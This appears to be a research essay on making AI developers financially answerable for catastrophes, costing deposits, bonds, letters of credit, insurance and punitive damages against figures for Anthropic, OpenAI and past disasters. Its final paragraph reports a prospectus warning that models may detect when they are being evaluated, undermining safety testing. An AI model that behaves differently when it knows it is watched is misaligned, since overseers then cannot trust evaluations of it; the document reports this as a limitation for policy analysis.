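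Valuation shows how much the owners have at stake, so it still helps in judging whether a deposit would change behaviour. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of shares in the listing and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, or about 1.3% of the company. If Anthropic forfeited $20 billion, each founder would lose roughly $255 million on paper. That is about as much as each planned to raise from the sale, but only 1.4% of the stake each would keep. This somewhat supports Trout's doubt that a deposit of this size would change how the heads of these companies act.

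### Cash that others are waiting for

Cash is a better measure of what a company can post this year, but Anthropic will probably need much of its cash for payments it has already agreed to make. Mint reports that the company had $587 billion of future lease and purchase obligations on 30 June, and that it then signed agreements with minimum payments of about $245 billion more. The minimum payments under the new agreements alone were almost twice its cash at the time.

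If Anthropic lost all its revenue, its cash could cover its computing contracts for two and a half years. Posting $20 billion would shorten that by about two months, and posting $100 billion would shorten it by about ten, leaving roughly 20 months. Anthropic does have revenue, but Williams calculates that it needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the cost of these contracts, and warns that it could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to its peak.

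Anthropic also has the option to borrow $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The Broadcom notes, worth up to $42 billion, are for equipment lease payments, so they would free some of Anthropic's cash but could not directly fund a trust for victims.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, Amazon will pay $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence or goes public, which it does not plan to do before 2027. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses would use up $20 billion in about five and a half months.

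The same computing contracts show that developers can take on very large obligations when they want to. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September. In the published prospectus, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Microsoft and its maximum payments to SpaceX were about $60 billion higher than in the draft. The increase is three times the BP trust, although Anthropic can leave most of the SpaceX contract.

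### Is ten days of capital spending a fair comparison?

The four big technology groups' operations bring in nearly $2 billion a day, but capital spending uses almost all of it. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news article, reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the groups' operations brought in $498 billion and their capital spending was $496.7 billion. A year earlier, operations had brought in $144.3 billion more than the groups spent.

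In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua. BP raised the money for its trust by suspending its dividend, but Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buying back their own shares to pay for data centres. Those buybacks had cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The two companies also plan to sell securities worth $85 billion and $95 billion.

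Capital spending shows how much money companies and investors will provide for something they expect to be profitable. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in data centres in 2027, more than three times what it raised in its IPO. Investors would be less willing to fund a deposit, which earns only interest. But the comparison shows that a company of this size could post a $20 billion deposit by delaying some construction, without giving up the business.

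### What would posting cost each year?

A company that posts cash still owns it, so the yearly cost is much smaller than the sum posted. Suppose Anthropic borrows $20 billion at 9% and puts it in a trust that buys Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Anthropic would pay $1.8 billion a year in interest. Three-month bills yielded 4.34% on 3 December (More, 2026, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*), so the trust would earn $868 million a year, leaving a net cost of $932 million.

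The 9% is the standard rate on the notes Anthropic may sell to Broadcom, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. These rates are only a rough guide to what outside investors would charge, partly because the lender can turn the notes into shares.

A letter of credit would be cheaper if banks would issue one that large. The best available guide to the fee is Anthropic's $15 billion credit line. The Business Times reports that the margin on this line is 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if the company has an A credit rating, and 1.25 points if it has the lowest investment-grade rating. The fee for a letter of credit is often about the same as the margin on a loan, since the bank risks not being repaid in both cases.

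| Method | Yearly rate | Cost of $20 billion | Cost of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit, A rating | 0.75% | $150 million | $750 million |
| Letter of credit, lowest investment grade | 1.25% | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
| Own cash, if the company gives up the interest | 4.34% | $868 million | $4.34 billion |
| Cash borrowed at 9%, after interest earned | 4.66% | $932 million | $4.66 billion |
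| Surety bond at the rate implied for offshore operators | 7% | $1.4 billion | $7 billion |
| Cash borrowed at 13%, after interest earned | 8.66% | $1.73 billion | $8.66 billion |

If Anthropic posted cash that it already holds in Treasury bills and kept the interest, it would lose almost no income. But it could not spend that money on anything else, and that flexibility is worth a lot to a company that expects to need far more computing.

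The letter-of-credit prices are probably too low. The three main rating agencies had not published a rating for Anthropic when it filed its prospectus, and its credit line was secured. A $20 billion letter would be larger than that credit line. Like sureties, the banks might ask for collateral. If they wanted the full sum in cash, Anthropic would pay both the 1.25% fee and the 4.66% cost of borrowing the cash. The total would be about $1.2 billion a year for $20 billion and $5.9 billion for $100 billion, more than posting the cash directly would cost.

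Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Posting $20 billion with money borrowed at 9% would cost a little over 1% of that a year, and posting $100 billion would cost almost 6%, or $4.66 billion. The larger cost would be a real burden, since it is more than Anthropic's operations brought in during the first half of 2026.

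### Paying in instalments

BP planned to deposit 15% of its trust in the first quarter, 10% in the second and 6.25% in each of the next twelve quarters. On the same schedule, an AI developer would have three and a half years to pay.

| Payment, $ billion | $20 billion fund | $100 billion fund | OpenAI at BP's share | Anthropic at BP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 3.0 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 25.8 |
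| Second quarter | 2.0 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| Each of the next 12 quarters | 1.25 | 6.25 | 8.25 | 10.75 |
| Total in the first year | 7.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Final total | 20 | 100 | 132 | 172 |

Anthropic could manage the $20 billion schedule. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, so the first year's payments would roughly equal a year of cash at that rate. It would have to use its savings for the $100 billion schedule. The first year's $37.5 billion would be in addition to about $71 billion for computing and other commitments.

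If each company had to pay the same share of its value as BP did, Anthropic's first-year payments would be almost as large as its payments for those commitments. OpenAI would have to pay more in the first quarter than it raised in its latest funding round.

After one year the fund would hold only 37.5% of the total, so most of the money would be missing if a disaster happened early. A letter of credit could cover the unpaid instalments, which would otherwise be only a promise. For the $20 billion fund, the letter would need to cover $17 billion after the first payment. At the 1.25% rate, that would cost about $213 million a year, falling as the fund filled up.

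### Would it hurt smaller developers or safety work?

A deposit of the same size for every developer would favour the richest. In October the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to Nairametrics, and that would not cover a $20 billion deposit.

If the deposit were 1.6% of each company's value, Mistral, valued at €11.7 billion in 2025, would have to deposit about €187 million. At BP's 10.6%, it would have to deposit about €1.2 billion. But a small company can cause as much harm as a large one, and a percentage rule would require the smallest deposits from the companies least able to pay victims. It would solve Shavell's problem of excluding small companies, but leave more of the judgment-proof problem in place. A shared pool could cover some of the shortfall, though larger developers would then be paying for the mistakes of smaller ones.

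Basing contributions on a company's value also works poorly when the company has other businesses. At the same share of value as BP, Alphabet, valued at $3.8 trillion, would have to provide about $402 billion. That is more than three times its cash, and most of it would reflect businesses such as search advertising. US nuclear owners pay per reactor, which ties their contributions more closely to the dangerous activity. AI developers' contributions might similarly be based on the computing they buy. A 10% charge on Anthropic's $70.7 billion of computing commitments due in the year to September 2027 would raise about $7.1 billion, close to the first-year payments for a $20 billion fund. A company that bought little computing would pay little at first and more as it grew.

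The other worry is that a developer would take the money from its safety research. This is plausible, because safety research rarely brings in revenue and a company short of money may cut it first. The need for cash could also push a company to release products sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the whole industry does. Posting a large deposit alone would put a developer at a disadvantage, much as slowing down alone would, so developers would more easily accept a rule that applied to all of them.

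For safety budgets, the relevant figure is the yearly cost, which is probably between $150 million and $1.7 billion for a $20 billion assurance. Anthropic could cover the higher figure by cutting about 2.5% from its payments for computing and other commitments in the year to September 2027. Its managers would choose whether to cut those payments or its safety teams, but a regulator could influence them by accepting a smaller assurance from developers that pass an independent safety audit. This would work only if the auditor could tell good safety work from bad, which insurers also find difficult.

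## How much of a catastrophe would a record-sized sum cover?

A fund the size of BP's $20 billion trust could have covered large US companies' direct losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage almost four times over. It would cover about 0.6% of the losses in a cyberattack scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and about 0.14% of the output the world lost to COVID-19. The threat of losing $20 billion would do little to prevent disasters that large, but it might stop a developer from breaking a specific safety commitment.

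### What large disasters cost

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It found that the outage disrupted 124 of these companies, for an average loss of about $44 million each. Parametrix, which arranges insurance against such outages, based its estimate on its monitoring of about 6,000 technology companies and its own model of business losses. Health care companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

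The worldwide cost was higher than the estimate, which leaves out smaller companies, most foreign ones and knock-on effects. Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. CyberCube, which also models cyber risk, put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reported.

There are only models of a much larger software disaster. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated how much GDP the world would lose over five years if an attack on a major payments system disrupted business worldwide. The loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest scenario to $16 trillion in the worst, with a probability-weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

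Lloyd's probabilities are less useful than its loss estimates because it describes them inconsistently. It gives the three versions a 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% chance of happening within five years, which makes the expected loss $140 billion. But it also calls them 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which matches those percentages only if they are yearly chances. In that case, the expected loss over five years would be nearly five times as large.

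The worst harm people commonly fear from AI misuse, short of extinction, is an engineered pandemic. COVID-19 is an imperfect stand-in, since an engineered disease could be much deadlier or could burn out sooner. *Avoiding Trillion-Dollar Delays* (Agarwal, 2025) estimates that the world lost $13.8 trillion in output to COVID-19 between 2020 and 2024. It compares the International Monetary Fund's forecasts from autumn 2019 with the Fund's estimates from autumn 2021, which excludes the effects of the war in Ukraine but means that the figures for later years are forecasts. Lloyd's (2024) estimates a similar average loss from a future pandemic, $13.6 trillion, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion.

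Estimates of lost output exclude the value of the lives lost. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* (Viscusi, 2023) values the 6.6 million deaths reported by the end of 2022 at $29.4 trillion. It uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death and would each pay $900 to remove it, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The paper uses $11.4 million for each American death and adjusts that figure for income in other countries.

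His total could be far too high or far too low. Adjusting for the ages of the people who died would roughly halve it. However, according to Down To Earth's *COVID-19*, the World Health Organization now estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

An early estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States alone was $16 trillion. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* breaks this down into $7.6 trillion of lost output, $4.4 trillion for deaths, $2.6 trillion for lasting illness and $1.6 trillion for mental health. In the *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*, Cutler and Summers took the lost output from official forecasts for 2020 to 2030 that were made in the first months of the pandemic. They also assumed 625,000 American deaths, but Viscusi counts 1.1 million by the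 end of 2022.

### What the record sums would pay

| Harm | Estimated cost | PG&E's $4.8 billion payment | BP's $20 billion trust | J&J's $61.5 billion promise | Anthropic's cash, about $249 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, Fortune 500 only | $5.4 billion | 89% | All | All | All |
| Lloyd's cyberattack, mildest version | $2.2 trillion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 11% |
| Lloyd's cyberattack, average | $3.5 trillion | 0.14% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
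| COVID-19, lost output | $13.8 trillion | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Lloyd's cyberattack, worst version | $16 trillion | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| COVID-19, lost output and deaths | $43 trillion | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.6% |

BP's trust would have paid about $3,000 per death if it had gone to the families of the people who died of COVID-19. Even the $2.1 trillion of margin at the world's clearing houses, which is held for other purposes, would cover only 15% of the output lost to the pandemic.

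A developer would owe less in damages than these totals. Courts usually base awards for a death on lost earnings and medical costs, and Viscusi notes that the value of a statistical life is about ten times a worker's lifetime earnings. Courts also often reject claims for lost business from people who suffered no injury or property damage. But even if a court awarded only a tenth of the output lost to COVID-19, BP's trust would cover just 1.4% of the award.

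The mildest Lloyd's scenario costs about 400 times as much as the CrowdStrike estimate, and a record-sized sum would be most useful for harms that cost between those two amounts. BP's trust equalled about 30% of what the oil spill eventually cost BP, and would be just under 10% of the higher estimates of Fukushima's cost.

### Why extinction has no price

Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. No sum could compensate for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim it.

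Viscusi's total implies an average of about $4.4 million per death. Multiplying that by eight billion people gives $35,000 trillion, hundreds of times the world's yearly output. But the value of a statistical life is based on small risks of death. Viscusi points out that it understates what people would need to be paid to accept certain death, and most people would not accept it for any sum. The figure also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

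Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning they could not pay the damages. Financial assurance can therefore help with extinction risk only by making developers more careful.

### How much must a company have at stake?

Shavell's model gives the amount a company must stand to lose before it will take enough care. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $5 billion a year, so it is well worth its cost.

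Now suppose the developer can lose only $130 billion, roughly the cash that Anthropic held before its listing. The precaution then saves it 0.5% of that, or $650 million a year. If the developer cares only about money, it will not spend $2 billion on the precaution.

In general, the developer takes the precaution only if

(*p* − *q*) × *A* > *c*

where *p* and *q* are the yearly chances of disaster without and with the precaution, *A* is the most the developer can lose (up to the full harm), and *c* is the yearly cost. Here *A* must be at least $2 billion ÷ 0.005, or $400 billion. That is twenty times BP's trust and well above Anthropic's estimated $249 billion after the listing.

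The developer would still pay for an equally effective precaution that cost less than $650 million, but would wrongly reject one that cost between $650 million and $5 billion.

Developers have even less financial reason to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller but no less likely. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro Law in New York, writes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a company has no financial reason to avoid further harm once the damages would bankrupt it. Suppose a system for shutting a model down quickly would cut the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion but leave the chance of disaster at 1% a year. The system would reduce expected harm by $5 billion a year. A developer with $130 billion or even $400 billion at stake would save nothing, because it would lose everything either way. If the system cost $2 billion a year, a developer would need $700 billion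 at stake before it was worth buying.

### Does posting money raise the stake?

If a developer with $130 billion moves $20 billion into a trust, that $20 billion is certain to be there for victims. But the developer can still lose at most $130 billion, so the sums above do not change.

Posting an assurance increases what a developer can lose if the money would otherwise be out of reach. Suppose the developer would have paid $40 billion of its $130 billion to shareholders, or spent it, before the victims won their case. Only $90 billion would have been at stake, and a $40 billion deposit would bring that back to $130 billion. A guarantee from a richer parent also adds to what the group can lose, as does new money from investors if the developer raised it only because of the requirement.

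### What shareholders already stand to lose

The $130 billion in the example counts only cash, and shareholders can lose much more than that. If Anthropic's shareholders expected the disaster to wipe out the company, the precaution would save them 0.5% of its $1.63 trillion value, or about $8 billion a year, so they would be willing to pay $2 billion for it. The precaution would be worth that price even if they expected to lose only about a quarter of the company's value. BP's shares fell by more than half after the oil spill.

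The founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The founders would bear about $200 million of the precaution's $2 billion cost, and it would reduce their expected losses by about $750 million a year.

This incentive may be weaker than it looks, partly because the shareholders lose the company only if investigators trace the harm to it and a court or government then punishes it. An engineered pandemic might leave no record of which model the attacker had used. If the company's chance of being caught and ruined is below about 25%, the $2 billion precaution is again not worth it to the shareholders.

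AI shareholders may also expect the government to rescue their companies. Trout (2025) argues that this is a danger if the catastrophe is large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the AI industry vital to the economy or national security. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill gives shareholders little reason to expect a rescue, because the government made BP pay, although BP relied on public emergency services and funds in the meantime. But the United States did not depend on BP as it might come to depend on a leading AI developer.

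The company may not believe in the danger. In his earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout suggests that the developers that most underestimate the risks are likely to be the most successful, since they hold back least. If Anthropic's managers believed that the precaution cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would be worth only about $800 million a year to the company, even if a catastrophe meant losing the whole business.

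Finally, a precaution that delays a new model may cost far more than its budget. In this example, the precaution saves shareholders at most 0.5% of the company's value each year, so a delay that let a competitor take customers worth 1% of that value would outweigh the saving.

### Weil's punitive damages

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by charging developers for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. Weil argues that current US law falls short because victims must prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are sums above compensation that punish the wrongdoer. He would make developers strictly liable and let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

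Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a small accident and a 0.001% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million a year. A court would have to add $1 billion of punitive damages to each small accident to charge the developer that much through those accidents alone, which is less than Anthropic's copyright settlement.

Weil also proposes compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. In a Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he proposed that the required insurance should grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This would suit new companies better than a flat deposit if someone could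 measure the capabilities and an insurer would sell the cover.

Trout raises several objections to the punitive damages. Such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably signal a larger danger may be hard to find, and juries' estimates of the danger would vary widely. A developer might also decide that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than safety work.

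Developers could also try to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That limit is sensible, but it gives juries another difficult quantity to estimate. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, there will have been no earlier case in which a court could award punitive damages against the developer.

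The legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem by making developers bear the risks they create.

### Trout and the nuclear model

Trout would copy strict liability from nuclear law, along with a limit on total liability and a rule that only the developer is liable, so that victims need not also sue its suppliers and customers. He would set the limit well above what developers could pay on their own, but he thinks a limit far above $200 billion would mainly make developers do less, without making them more careful.

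The worked example supports the opposite conclusion, because the developer in it buys the precaution only if it stands to lose $400 billion. The disagreement is about whether such precautions exist. Trout believes that larger penalties do little to increase spending on safety when the disaster is very rare, whereas the example assumes that another $2 billion would halve the risk. Nobody has good evidence about which view is right for AI.

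Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because nuclear insurers also inspect plants and advise their owners. Members of the nuclear mutual insurer must join an industry body called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After a utility ignored its warnings, the institute once took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But insurers will not cover anything close to $200 billion for one AI developer, so Trout turns to the state for the largest risks.

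He proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. A yearly version of this fee would solve the problem in the worked example without anyone posting $1 trillion. A developer with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would pay $10 billion a year. The $2 billion precaution would halve the fee to $5 billion, so the developer would buy it.

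The risk is hard to estimate, so Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers' own, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the scheme pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy if most of the other experts are honest. Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

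This method rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong. If they estimated the chance at 0.1% when it was really 1%, the precaution would cut the fee by only $500 million, and the developer would reject it. Trout's fee would still track the risk more closely than the old US nuclear indemnity fees, which depended only on a plant's maximum power.

Trout would use the money partly to match developers' spending on shared safety research. He adopts a formula called quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project gets $4 million if one developer gives $4 million, but $16 million if four developers give $1 million each, so the state adds most to the research that several developers want.

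*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) prefers layers of coverage like those of Price-Anderson, with the government committing in advance to pay for the top layer. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness or a share of the premiums.

But existing layers of nuclear coverage would be much too small for the harms in the table. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimums under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability: €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is less than a third of the CrowdStrike estimate. The paper adds that insurers and claimants might disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

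Critics also doubt the comparison because nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are centrally controlled and have clear physical limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that the right comparison is with civilian nuclear power, where private companies run the plants. That answers the objection about control, but the paper concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a reactor accident.

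### A bond against broken commitments

If a developer forfeits a bond for breaking a commitment, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model before release, the bond only has to be larger than the developer's gain from the breach, however much harm the breach might cause.

If a developer gains *g* by breaking the commitment and inspectors catch it with probability *d*, the bond must be larger than *g*/*d*. If the developer could save $2 billion by skipping the tests, the bond must exceed $2.5 billion when the chance of being caught is 80%, and $20 billion, the size of BP's trust, when the chance is 10%. Both amounts are far below the $400 billion the developer would need to have at stake for the threat of a disaster to persuade it to spend that $2 billion.

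If a breach let the developer release a model before its competitors, the gain could be much larger than the cost of the tests. If an early release added 1% to Anthropic's value, the gain would be about $16 billion. Even with an 80% chance of being caught, the bond would have to be a little over $20 billion to deter the breach.

A bond of this kind protects the public only if keeping the commitment makes the model safer. A developer could run every promised test and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft prospectus says the company's models may detect when it is evaluating them, and calls this "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.
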